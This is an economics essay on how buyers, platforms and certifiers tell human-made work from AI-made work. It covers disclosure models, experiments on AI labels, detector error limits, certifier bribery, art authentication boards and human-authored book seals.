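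Employers can also watch applicants work. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations and tests for the more valuable jobs. Interviews take up an employer's time, so few people would hold them for a $100 job, but AI may make them cheaper too. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes an experiment in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed 70,000 applicants. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after 30 days. Cheaper interviews would help newcomers because employers could interview more people with no reviews. Interviews will work as a signal only as long as applicants can't get the answers from an AI system.

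Galdin's other suggestion is a paid trial, in which the employer hires someone for the first 10% of a job. At the average winning bid of $108, a trial costs about $11, so an employer could try three newcomers for $33. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers valued a freelancer at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th, so a trial looks like good value if it reveals the difference. But the employer still has to judge three pieces of unfinished code, and small buyers often hire a freelancer because they can't do that.

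A deposit would directly recreate Spence's gap in costs. If a project that pays $1,100 for a genuine security flaw required a $25 deposit with each report and kept it if the report was false, someone sending chatbot-generated reports with a 2% chance of being right would expect to win $22 and lose $24.50 on each, so sending them would no longer be worthwhile. A researcher who is right 60% of the time would expect to win $660 and lose $10. But a deposit would do little about curl's present problem, because most of the reports it receives are accurate. It would also deter honest beginners who are right one time in fifty, and anyone for whom $25 is a lot of money.

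curl has chosen limits that treat everyone alike. Since late October it has let each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at a time, with or without AI, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. A newcomer with one good idea loses nothing by this. It also takes reports of minor flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them, a change that Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes entirely to the flood of reports. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own voice, though a chatbot can be told to be brief. The end of the rewards was harsher on beginners, because a stranger who finds a serious flaw now earns nothing for it.

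Buyers' simplest response is to buy only from people they already know. An editor who stops reading unsolicited pitches and commissions from twelve regulars no longer needs writing to signal skill or effort, but a gardener who has never published can't get a commission. Kessler recommends that applicants make contact in person, because an hour spent having coffee with an employee is an hour they can't spend on another application. As he says, that shows interest in the job. It is weak evidence of ability, though, because the meeting is hardest to arrange for people who live far away, work long shifts or don't know anyone at the firm, however good they are.

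## What do buyers conclude from an AI label, or from its absence?

A writer pitching an article to an editor they have never met can promise that no chatbot was involved, admit that one was, or leave the subject out. In principle, the editor learns something in each case.

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises a result that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached separately in 1981. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, and buyers know they can, buyers become so sceptical of silence that only the worst seller keeps quiet.

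Suppose a magazine receives equal numbers of articles worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 to it, depending on how much human work went into them. If no writer proves how much of the work was human, the editor pays the average, $60. Writers with $100 and $80 articles do better by showing their notes and drafts. The remaining articles are worth $40 on average, so writers with $60 articles show theirs too. That cuts the average to $30, and writers with $40 articles do the same. Only writers with $20 articles show nothing, so the editor can infer that an article without proof is worth $20.

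The cost of proof weakens the result only a little. If assembling the evidence costs $15, writers of $40 articles don't bother, because proof would raise their price by only $10, and articles without proof sell for $30. Missing evidence weakens the result more. Suppose half the writers at each level threw their drafts away. The editor can't tell these writers from those who are hiding their drafts, so unproved articles sell for about $51. The writer of a $20 article gets about $31 more than it is worth, without lying. The economist Ronald Dye made the underlying point in 1985 about sellers who may not have the relevant information.

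### When nobody can check the claim

Drafts are poor proof of human authorship because a chatbot can write them too. If the editor can't check who wrote a pitch, the $20 writers also promise that their work is human. Every pitch then carries that promise, and the editor goes back to paying $60. Some buyers do worse because they believe such promises, like the eBay bidders who paid extra for baseball cards that sellers had only described as high quality.

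An admission of AI use is easier to believe because it lowers the price, so few people would make it falsely. The lower price also gives sellers who did use AI a reason not to admit it. Suppose 50 human articles are worth $100 each, 50 machine articles are worth $20 each, and buyers who can't tell them apart pay the average value of $60. If 6 of the 50 machine sellers disclose their AI use, they get $20 each instead of $60, and the average value of the unlabelled articles rises to about $62.50. All the other sellers, including the 44 who didn't disclose, get about $2.50 more each.

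In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 5 of 41 freelancers said they disclose AI use upfront, 16 said they do so only if the client asks, and 3 said they avoid it. Many thought AI use was so common that raising it would be awkward, so not all of this is concealment. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people reported up to 40% less AI use at work for themselves than for others. Researchers who took part in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) described the statements about AI use that accompany papers as an "honour" system, because nobody verifies them, and one would mention AI only if its role was substantial.

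Full disclosure can also fail if buyers draw no conclusion from missing proof. In the example with five kinds of article and free, reliable proof, if the editor treats any article without proof as typical and pays $60, writers whose articles are worth $60 or less have no reason to prove anything. The editor then pays $60 for articles worth $40 on average. Many shoppers seem to make the same mistake when food labels omit nutritional figures. According to *When Life Gives You AI*, producers with good figures tend to volunteer them, producers with bad ones often don't, and demand shifts when the law makes everyone publish them.

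### What a label does to opinions and to payment

How much a seller loses by admitting AI use depends on whether researchers ask people for an opinion or for money.

In 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, people rated writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to. Raj, Berg and Seamans report this in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* puts the average drop at 6.2%, enough to take a story from 7 out of 10 to about 6.6. The researchers tried humanising the AI and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably removed the penalty, which they trace to a feeling that the work is less authentic. Their earlier paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), found that disclosing AI use made no meaningful difference to how people rated creative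 writing, possibly because an effect this small is easy to miss in a few experiments.

An AI label may lower readers' opinion of the creator more than their opinion of the work. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people read human-written news, travel, health and joke texts labeled as the work of a person, a person with AI help, or an AI. Readers who thought AI was involved were less satisfied and thought the creator less qualified, but they judged the text just as original and trustworthy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 further experiments in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, whether or not participants already suspected it.

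*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested whether an AI label changes what readers will pay for a story. In the study, 654 Americans read the opening of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and half knew ChatGPT had. The text stopped midway, and readers said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the rest. A random draw then set the price, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid it, so nobody could gain by giving a false figure.

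The AI label lowered a combined quality score by 0.28 standard deviations. It also lowered the average offer for the story's ending by 0.2 cents, from a base of about 18 cents, and typing time by under 2%, but neither drop was distinguishable from zero. About 37% of readers said they would pay more for human writing. Among these readers, those who saw the AI label offered about as much for the ending as those who didn't, but later rated the story half a standard deviation lower. Abel and Johnson point out that people had already started the story, so a label might still stop them from picking one up. They also note that people paid in private, so they couldn't win others' approval by supporting a human author.

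*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports on a larger market with 1,025 participants. People designed small computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and a second AI model designed others by instructing the same agent. Buyers then offered up to a dollar to play one of these games for at least a minute instead of a plain version. Without labels, they offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for people's. With labels showing who had designed each game, they offered 6.0 cents more, and the difference between the two figures could easily be chance. Buyers without labels could not tell which games the AI had designed. Buyers with labels correctly remembered who had designed 93% of the games, so they had noticed the labels, but the labels did not clearly change what they would pay.

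A machine wrote all the code in that experiment, even for the human games, so buyers who value handiwork may have seen little difference between the two kinds of game. The sums were also tiny. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that the result extends to music or books, where buyers follow particular artists. Still, these two experiments are better evidence about markets than surveys such as *Struggle Premium* (2026), in which 73% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work but did not have to do so.

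News may be an exception. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which readers said they preferred detailed disclosures of how a newsroom used AI and who was accountable. Those disclosures led readers to check sources more, but reduced reported trust and subscriptions. People who pay for news are partly paying for someone to take responsibility for it, which isn't true of a one-minute game.

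### Crediting good work to people

Buyers who see no label guess who made a work, and they tend to assume that a person made the works they like. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which readers of a blog judged whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named a favourite. Of the 9,152 readers who had judged their own favourite, 77% thought a person made it, compared with 55% of everyone else who judged the same pictures. After allowing for each person's habits and each picture's general appearance, the gap was 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same for AI-made favourites as for human ones, and it appeared for all 50 pictures.

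Disliking AI art did little to stop people from choosing it. Of the people with the lowest opinion of it, 47% picked an AI-made work as their favourite, and 80% of those people believed a human had made it.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems and then guessed who wrote each. Each extra point on a seven-point scale made a reader 11.5 percentage points more likely to say "human", even though the AI's poems had higher ratings. Poems that readers thought were human work scored 0.89 points higher than those they thought were AI work. Telling other readers that a named poet, rather than an AI program, had written the poems raised scores by a similar amount, 0.81 points.

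If buyers behave like this, a seller of attractive machine work gets credit for human authorship without claiming it, and a human artist whose picture people don't enjoy is more likely to be suspected of using a machine. But the study recorded no purchases, and Chen and colleagues treat any effect on markets as a hypothesis. Their respondents were readers of one blog, and the organiser had chosen pictures that were difficult to classify. The data also cannot show whether people infer a human maker from their enjoyment of a picture or enjoy it more because they already think a person made it.

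### When a platform should require labels

If sellers won't label their work voluntarily, a platform can require them to. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models the platform's decision. Revenue rises with the quality viewers perceive, and the platform keeps a share *r* of it. A human work has quality 1 and costs *c* to make, while an AI work has quality *v* and costs only δ*c*. Viewers who see an AI label value the work at *fv*. Because some audiences mind AI more than others, *f* differs between creators and is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The platform's detector is right with probability β.

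With no labelling rule, someone who uses AI expects to earn (1 − *r*)[β*fv* + (1 − β)*v*] − δ*c*, because the platform labels whatever the detector catches. Under a labelling rule, creators who use AI must also choose whether to disclose it. In the table, *k* is the further loss of trust when hidden AI use is discovered, and *p* is the platform's penalty.

| Creator's choice under the rule | Expected profit |
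|---|---|
| Make the work without AI | (1 − *r*) − *c* |
| Use AI and label it | (1 − *r*)*fv* − δ*c* |
| Use AI and hide it | (1 − *r*)[β(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − β)*v*] − δ*c* |

Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with *r* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5, β = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8. If AI also halves production costs, and the platform sets whatever penalty earns it the most, the rule changes the outcome as follows:

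| | AI quality 0.8 | AI quality 1 | AI quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators who use AI | 33% → 20% | 60% → 36% | 100% → 100% |
| Works that are AI-made but carry no label | 13% → 0% | 24% → 0% | 40% → 31% |
| Viewer engagement (all human work = 1) | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.94 | 1.40 → 1.31 |
| Creators' total profit | down 3% | down 11% | down 9% |

When AI work is as good as human work, a disclosure rule helps the platform. Without it, some creators use AI for audiences who dislike it and hope to escape detection. A penalty of about 11% of a human work's revenue makes hiding AI use unprofitable, and these creators go back to working by hand. When AI work is twice as good, nobody works by hand. A penalty would then only punish good work, so the platform sets it at zero, 77% of creators hide their AI use, and the platform would do better without the rule.

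With these values, requiring labels benefits the platform only when AI quality is between about 0.64 and 1.36 times human quality. Below that range, nobody uses AI. If AI saves only a tenth of the cost, the range narrows to roughly 0.93 to 1.07. Creators as a group are worse off wherever the rule applies.

The model assumes that the average audience values a labelled work at half its quality, which is a severe penalty for honesty. The experiments above found a 6% drop in ratings and none in payment, although Wu and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment in which customers bought significantly less once they learned that a sales agent was a chatbot. If the chance of detection is 60%, creators would label their work without a threat of punishment as long as their audience valued it at 77% or more of its quality, and a 6% drop leaves it at 94%. If the chance of detection is only 20%, the threshold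 rises to 95%, so even a 6% drop makes hiding AI use the better choice. Freelancers who don't disclose their AI use probably face a similarly low chance of detection, because few clients check.

A more serious omission is that viewers in the model draw no conclusion from a missing label. They value unlabelled work at its full quality even when a quarter of the work on the platform is hidden AI work. Human creators therefore never suffer from suspicion, and those wrongly accused clear their names through a free appeal. The model thus leaves out the main benefit that labels might bring to people who work by hand.

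### Does unlabelled work look more genuine?

Viewers react to a missing label, though not always sensibly. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge whether news posts were true. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-made picture. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI picture, and a third saw some wrong or missing labels.

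As intended, labels slightly increased how often people correctly rejected false claims that came with AI pictures, from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels also believed more false claims that came with human-made pictures, and fewer true claims that came with labelled AI pictures. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones. They used a label about who made the picture to decide whether the story was true. The group with faulty labels relied on them as well.

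*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar "implied truth effect" for fact-checking warnings. When only some items carry a warning, the others gain credibility, even after researchers explain how the warnings work. Most of the contrary evidence comes from text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found no such effect when news headlines carried AI labels, and Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility. Pictures may work differently. These experiments all measured belief in claims, so they are only indirect evidence of what a buyer would pay for an unlabelled picture.

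Labels can also create suspicion. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles that human hosts had written, and described some of them as AI-written. This lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A magazine that labels three of its forty articles tells readers that it publishes a mixture, and they may look more closely at the other thirty-seven.

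### Does exposure to fakes hurt genuine work?

Warnings about AI can make people doubt true and false news alike. *Echoes of Doubt* showed 897 Canadian adults videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Afterwards they called more news false, but they were no better at telling false stories from true ones. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argues that whole societies could come to discount all digital evidence, and that every transaction would then carry an "epistemic tax", the added cost of establishing what is real. He supports this with cases of fraud and election interference but doesn't measure how much trust has fallen.

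Lower trust doesn't always mean lower sales. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell AI images from real ones. Their trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations, and their trust in the newspaper also fell. Yet their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterward, and after five months the newspaper had kept 1.1% more of them as subscribers, which cut subscriber losses by about a third.

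Readers who doubt all pictures have more use for an outlet that checks them. Similarly, after forgery scandals, documented artworks rose in price and undocumented ones fell. General doubt may therefore help trusted sellers at the expense of unknown ones. The newspaper studied only its own readers, so the experiment can't show what happens to an unknown freelance photographer.

### Calling genuine evidence fake

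Doubt also lets people dismiss true evidence, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. This matters to anyone who sells evidence, because a genuine recording is worth less if the person in it can plausibly call it a fake. *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-made political video, lists an Associated Press report from September 2025 that President Trump said a video of objects being thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his own team had indicated that it was real.

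In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2023) tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing true stories as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. Claiming the story was misinformation won more support than staying silent or apologising, among supporters of both parties. The claim worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it didn't lower people's trust in the media generally.

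The finding that denials fail against video is the less certain one. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) consider the video results inconclusive, because denials in which politicians accused their opponents of smearing them showed some signs of working. They also question the assumption that people readily believe what they see. The experiments came before generators such as Sora 2, whose clips people now often mistake for real footage, so a denial may be more plausible today.

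Audiences don't always believe someone who claims that a recording is AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines replies to a Sudanese public figure who said this about a damaging recording of him. Most commenters rejected the claim. They thought AI couldn't produce the inside jokes and local slang, and some pointed to his reputation. The first reason will weaken as models improve, but the second doesn't depend on the technology. A fact-check can also wipe out the support that a politician gains from a false denial, according to *cry fake news and gain support*, a summary of Schiff and colleagues' research.

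## Do trustworthy certifiers emerge, and what makes them fail?

A certifier is a third party that checks a claim about a good and vouches for it to buyers, as a fact-checker does when confirming that a recording is genuine. Certifiers can make money when buyers pay more for certified goods than for uncertified ones. In the market for gardening articles, magazines pay $100 for an article they know a person wrote and $20 for one they know a machine wrote. When they can't tell, they pay a price in between that rises with the share of human articles. Suppose a certificate costs $10. A human writer who buys one keeps $90, so it is worth buying once the uncertified price drops below $90, which happens when fewer than 87.5% of articles are human. Anyone who can check an article for less than $10 can then make a profit selling certificates.

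As writers buy certificates, machine work makes up more of the uncertified articles, and their price falls towards $20. This gives the remaining human writers a reason to buy certificates too. A certified writer earns $20 per article after paying the fee and the $70 cost of making it. Without a certifier, human writers would leave once their share of articles fell below 62.5%.

A certifier can also make a market that works well worse. When 90% of articles are human, the uncertified price is $92 and writers earn $22. But if magazines come to expect a certificate, an article without one looks like machine work, so human writers pay $10 for a certificate and earn $20. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that certification can make the uncertified market collapse and leave welfare low, mostly because of its effect on the market rather than its direct cost. Human writers who can't get a certificate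 would lose the most, since their price would fall from $92 to $20.

### How often a certifier can be wrong

A machine seller pays $10 to apply for a certificate that would raise an article's price by $80. Applying loses money on average only if the certifier wrongly passes fewer than 12.5% of machine articles. A human writer who spends $70 on an article earns $20 if it passes and loses $60 if it fails, because it then sells for only $20 and the fee is not refunded. Writing for the certified market is therefore profitable on average only if the certifier wrongly rejects fewer than 25% of human articles.

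The fee changes both limits:

| Fee | Machine sellers stay out if the wrong-pass rate is below | Human writers stay if the wrong-rejection rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 6.25% | 31.25% |
| $10 | 12.5% | 25% |
| $20 | 25% | 12.5% |
| $30 | 37.5% | 0% |

The two limits always add up to 37.5%, so a certifier that raises its fee to deter machine sellers has to make fewer mistakes about human sellers.

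Human writers can still profit when a certifier is slightly over the limit. With a $10 fee and a wrong-pass rate of 15%, machine sellers keep applying until the certified price falls to about $87, and human writers earn about $7 if the check never rejects them. At about 16.7%, the price falls to $80 and they earn nothing. In Epoch AI's tests with AI imitations of an author, Pangram and GPTZero had wrong-pass rates just under 12.5%, low enough to support a $10 certificate. Originality.ai's rate was too high, and on scientific writing all three had rates that were too high.

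Those limits assume one attempt per fee. If the certifier allows free resubmissions, three tries at a 5% wrong-pass rate give a machine seller a 14% chance of passing at least once, enough to make applying worthwhile. Charging for every try restores the 12.5% limit and lets honest writers appeal for $10 each time. If errors were independent, honest writers could tolerate a wrong-rejection rate of 67%, but a check that wrongly rejects a writer's work because of its style will probably reject the next version too.

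Charging for each try doesn't help if sellers can run the same detector themselves. They can then submit only the articles that pass and sell the rest for the usual $20. If the detector wrongly passes 1% of machine articles, 30,000 of them would add 300 to a certified pool of 900 human articles. The certified price would fall to $80, and human writers would only break even.

Low-priced goods leave less money to pay for checking. Suppose an article costs a person $2.10 to write and sells for $3 with a certificate and 60 cents without. The writer can pay at most 90 cents for certification, but a reviewer earning $30 an hour who spends five minutes on the article costs $2.50. Based on Desai and colleagues' figures, a software check costs about 38 cents with Pangram and 3 cents with a general-purpose model. But a certifier that charged only 3 cents would attract sellers of machine-written articles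 unless it wrongly passed no more than about 1% of those articles. Otherwise, it would have to charge well above its costs to keep those sellers away.

### Vague certificates and bribes

A certifier may profit most by revealing very little about quality. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that in a range of markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard, and can still take much of the gain from trade.

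The five kinds of article worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20, depending on how much human work went into them, show how this can happen. Suppose a certifier offers the same seal to all of them, and magazines assume that any article without it is the $20 kind. A sealed article sells for the average, $60, so every writer will pay up to $40 for the seal. Every article then carries it, so the certifier collects $40 an article and the magazines learn nothing. If the certifier instead disclosed exactly how much of each article was human, its most profitable fee would be $30. Only writers of the top three kinds would pay it, which brings in an average of $18 across all articles. The $40 fee depends on buyers assuming the worst about unsealed work. Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

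A certifier may also sell false certificates. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asks when the fear of losing future customers is enough to prevent this. In the model, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the certifier charges a fee *p*, and a check costs *c*. The certifier can offer a seller a false top grade in return for a bribe, of which it keeps a fraction λ after the costs of hiding it. Buyers discover the true quality after they use the product, and nobody trusts the certifier again after one lie. The certifier can stay honest only if

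δ ≥ λ(1 − *p*) / [λ(1 − *p*) + (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*)],

where δ is how much a dollar of profit in the next period is worth to the certifier today.

Suppose the best product is worth $100, checks are free and the certifier keeps the whole bribe. With a $5 fee, the certifier stays honest only if it values a dollar next period at about 96 cents or more today. A $25 fee earns an honest certifier the most and lowers that threshold to 86 cents. Honesty is easiest to sustain at a fee of about $29, so a fee higher than a monopolist would choose may protect buyers better. Strausz also shows that one large certifier can stay honest at a lower fee than several small ones, because it has more future business to lose.

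This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify cheap articles, since human writers can't afford the fees that make honesty profitable for a certifier. The assumption that buyers always learn the truth is a bigger problem. A magazine may never find out who wrote an article, and if only one false certificate in ten comes to light, the threat of losing future business is a much weaker deterrent. Even where customers can check, certifiers sometimes lower their standards. Strausz mentions a German laboratory that performed 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease, after which the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle. *Intermediaries Revisited* describes repeated allegations of laxity and collusion against even the most established certifiers, and cites the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

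Vague certificates can discourage bribery. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that if every seller gets the same certificate, none has a reason to pay a bribe for a better one. But sellers then have no reason to improve their work either.

### Why art authenticators stopped giving opinions

Art authentication broke down in two ways, and bribery was not the main problem in either.

Knoedler, a New York gallery founded in 1846, vouched for the paintings it sold. From the 1990s a dealer named Glafira Rosales brought the gallery unknown paintings supposedly by Rothko, Pollock and others, which Pei-Shen Qian had painted in Queens. Knoedler and a second dealer resold about 60 of them for more than $80 million. In 2003 the International Foundation for Art Research, an independent certifier, declined to endorse one of the "Pollocks". Knoedler refunded that buyer's $2 million and kept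 selling Rosales's pictures. The next year it sold Domenico and Eleanore De Sole a fake Rothko for $8.3 million and gave them a list of experts who had viewed it. Several of those experts later said they had never authenticated the painting. The gallery closed in 2011, and the De Soles settled their lawsuit in 2016.

The independent boards closed because owners sued them. The film-maker Joe Simon-Whelan owned a self-portrait attributed to Andy Warhol that the Warhol board twice rejected, stamping it "DENIED". He sued in 2007 and gave up in 2010, by which time the Warhol foundation had spent about $7 million defending itself. The foundation shut the board, and the committees that authenticated works by Jean-Michel Basquiat and Keith Haring also closed in 2012. A group of collectors still sued the Haring foundation in 2014, seeking at least $40 million for calling their works fake, but a judge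 dismissed the case the next year.

An authenticator earns little or nothing from a correct opinion but risks an expensive lawsuit, because the owner of a rejected picture may lose millions and so has a strong reason to sue. If a board gives 500 opinions a year and spends $7 million defending one lawsuit every 14 years, its legal costs average $1,000 an opinion, even if it wins every case.

Auction houses face a more manageable risk. They earn a commission on each sale, and their guarantee against forgery usually covers only a refund, for about five years. They can also decline a picture without publishing an opinion on its authenticity, which gives the owner fewer grounds to sue. Buyers bear the risk that proof of a forgery emerges after the guarantee expires.

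### Seals for human work

Since 2025 several organisations have begun to offer seals for human work, mostly for books. The best known is Human Authored, which the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, opened to its members in January 2025. In March 2026 the Guild opened it to anyone with a book published in the United States (Somers, 2026, *Authors Guild Officially Launches Human Authored Certification Program*). Britain's Society of Authors uses the same mark, and so does The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program*, which began in November 2026.

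The rival schemes differ in the evidence they ask for:

| Scheme | Evidence | Price | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (US) | Identity check and a signed declaration | $10 a book, free to Guild members | Thousands of books |
| Human Authored (Canada) | Signed declaration by a union member | Members only | Close to 100 authors by the first morning |
| VerifiedHuman | Voluntary commitment to published standards | Pay what you can | Members in more than 25 countries |
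| The Authenticity Initiative | Pledge, plus a look at the author's online presence | $50 a year | No count |
| Verify My Writing | A score of at least 95 out of 100 from Pangram | Up to $90 to scan, $10 for certificates | No count |
| Books By People | Accounts of how the book was written, manuscript history and "signature analysis" | Publisher membership | No count |

The American figure comes from the Authors Guild itself. AI CERTs, a training company, gives the trial-period total as 5,000 titles from 3,000 members. The Canadian figure comes from *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans* (2026) by John Degen, who helped set up the programme. Even 5,000 titles is small compared with the more than 300,000 new e-books Amazon was receiving each month in late 2025.

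The numbers may be low partly because the seal doesn't raise a book's price. In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, the publishing commentator Friedman sees no evidence that readers pay more for certified books. That fits the experiments in which AI labels barely changed what people paid. The founder of Verify My Writing told her that writers buy its seal out of pride and to stand out. If readers pay the same either way, a writer who spends $100 on a seal gets nothing back in sales, however good the check is.

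### Promises

Human Authored, VerifiedHuman and the Authenticity Initiative rely on authors' own declarations, so a determined liar passes close to 100% of the time. A $10 fee won't deter someone who expects to gain $80, so any deterrence has to come from the penalty.

The penalty for misusing the American mark could be severe. According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, an author who uses it on AI-generated text breaches the licence, infringes the trademark and may be defrauding readers. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, told Friedman that few authors would risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The arithmetic supports her, since even a 1 in 1,400 chance of paying $100,000 would outweigh a $70 gain. But the Guild would first have to prove that a machine wrote the text, and it says it doesn't check manuscripts because no truly reliable test exists. Rasenberger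 also said that any lawsuit costs at least six figures and that verifying a person costs about $2. That leaves about $8 of each non-member's first $10, so one $100,000 case would use up what remains from 12,500 new authors.

The best detectors now catch wholly machine-written books while flagging very few human texts, so the Guild's doubts about testing are more convincing for lightly edited prose. Friedman worries more about ordinary authors who aren't candid than about scammers. Based on conversations with small presses, she guesses that 25% to 50% of works, particularly nonfiction, contain some AI text. In research publishing, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) cites a study that found two AI declarations in 200 randomly chosen articles.

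Honest authors can also be unsure what they are promising. The Guild's launch announcement allowed AI for brainstorming and outlining, but its FAQ allows this only "at a very high level" and treats using AI to develop characters and plot as outside the spirit of the mark. Authortegrity, a certification app since put on hold, was going to count a book as human if people created at least half of it, according to Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*.

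The Guild's penalties appear to be untested. Writer Beware recalls a cover artist who swore that a piece was made without AI and was lying, but no certifier was involved. The Authenticity Initiative says it would remove a member who lied this way and permanently ban the pen name, though the ban would matter little to someone with 20 other pen names.

Degen calls the Canadian mark a promise to the reader and doesn't offer it as proof. That may be enough for a novelist with a following, because readers who already trusted the author have something to hold the author to. It does much less for an unknown writer, who most needs a seal.

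### Inspecting the finished work

Verify My Writing doesn't depend on authors' honesty, but an author can run a manuscript through Pangram first, rewrite the flagged passages and pay for the seal only when the score is high enough. Any detector that sellers can also buy has this weakness.

Jeffrey Anthony describes a stricter proposal for music in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026). His Musical Form Institute is developing the Certificate of Embodied Production, a mark for recordings made without generative AI, pitch correction or software that shifts notes onto an exact beat. The standard is specific enough to test, which "human-made" often isn't, but it would also exclude much music that most listeners would call human.

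Platforms also inspect work. Deezer tags the AI tracks it detects. In January 2026, Bandcamp, an online music shop, banned music made wholly or largely by AI, and it asks users to report suspicious tracks. A platform can enforce such a rule on its own pages, but a banned seller can go elsewhere. Anthony raises this objection to Cynthia Zhu's proposal, in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026), that the distributors that upload songs to streaming services make artists declare whether their music is human. Zhu thinks enforcement would cost distributors almost nothing, but Anthony expects investigations, appeals and lawsuits, much like those that closed the art boards.

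Writers already lose work when clients wrongly reject their writing as AI-generated. A ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience told NPR (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026) that a prospective client had emailed her to say several detectors had flagged a sample she wrote herself. She let it go because the job was small. Most people in her position would probably do the same, so clients seldom learn about their mistakes.

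### Drafts and edit logs

A certifier can also ask how a work was made. Books By People interviews publishers and then examines each book's manuscript history and rights agreements, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur*, a Norwegian news item. Three disputes in 2026 tested the value of this kind of evidence.

Jerry Falade, a chemistry doctoral student in Dallas, had a two-book deal reported at $2.4 million for his first crime novel. His agents withdrew the book in July, saying they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI use. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that Falade denied writing the book with AI and cited time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages. The agents never announced that a machine had written the book, and they had not run a detector.

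In November a British agent dropped Kathryn O'Connor Mertens after a publisher ran her novel *Wild Horse Country* through Pangram. In the letter, which Schmidt reprints, the agent described eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans but said significant doubt remained. In a statement reported in The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026), she denied using AI.

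The third author, Thélyson Orélien, had reached the longlist for France's Prix Goncourt. He denied using AI and began compiling evidence but gave up in October, according to *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel's origins amid AI allegations* (Glorieux, 2026). His Canadian publisher dropped him after finding signs of AI use in early versions of the manuscript.

Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, explains why drafts are poor evidence that a person wrote a work. A writer can load notes and half-finished chapters into a chatbot and ask it to repair the plot, so someone who used AI heavily may still have many drafts. She sensibly advises writers not to go out of their way to create a paper trail, but the Orélien case gives publishers a reason to ask for drafts anyway, because early versions can expose a false claim.

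Software that logs every edit produces stronger evidence because it shows the text being typed over time, but it can't show whether the writer was copying from a second screen. Retyping a 1,500-word article at 40 words a minute takes about 38 minutes, or $19 at $30 an hour, which a seller of machine-written work would spend to gain $80. Retyping a 90,000-word novel takes 37.5 hours and costs $1,125, more than many self-published novels earn. An edit log is therefore a costly signal for long works until somebody writes a program that imitates human typing.

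### Vouching without a certificate

Buyers can do without a certifier if someone they already trust vouches for the work. Strausz's reasoning about large certifiers also applies to publishers. A publisher with 500 titles risks readers' trust in all of them when it releases one bad book, while a freelancer with one article has little to lose. But a publisher can only vouch for what it knows, and Falade's agents had relied on his own account of his AI use.

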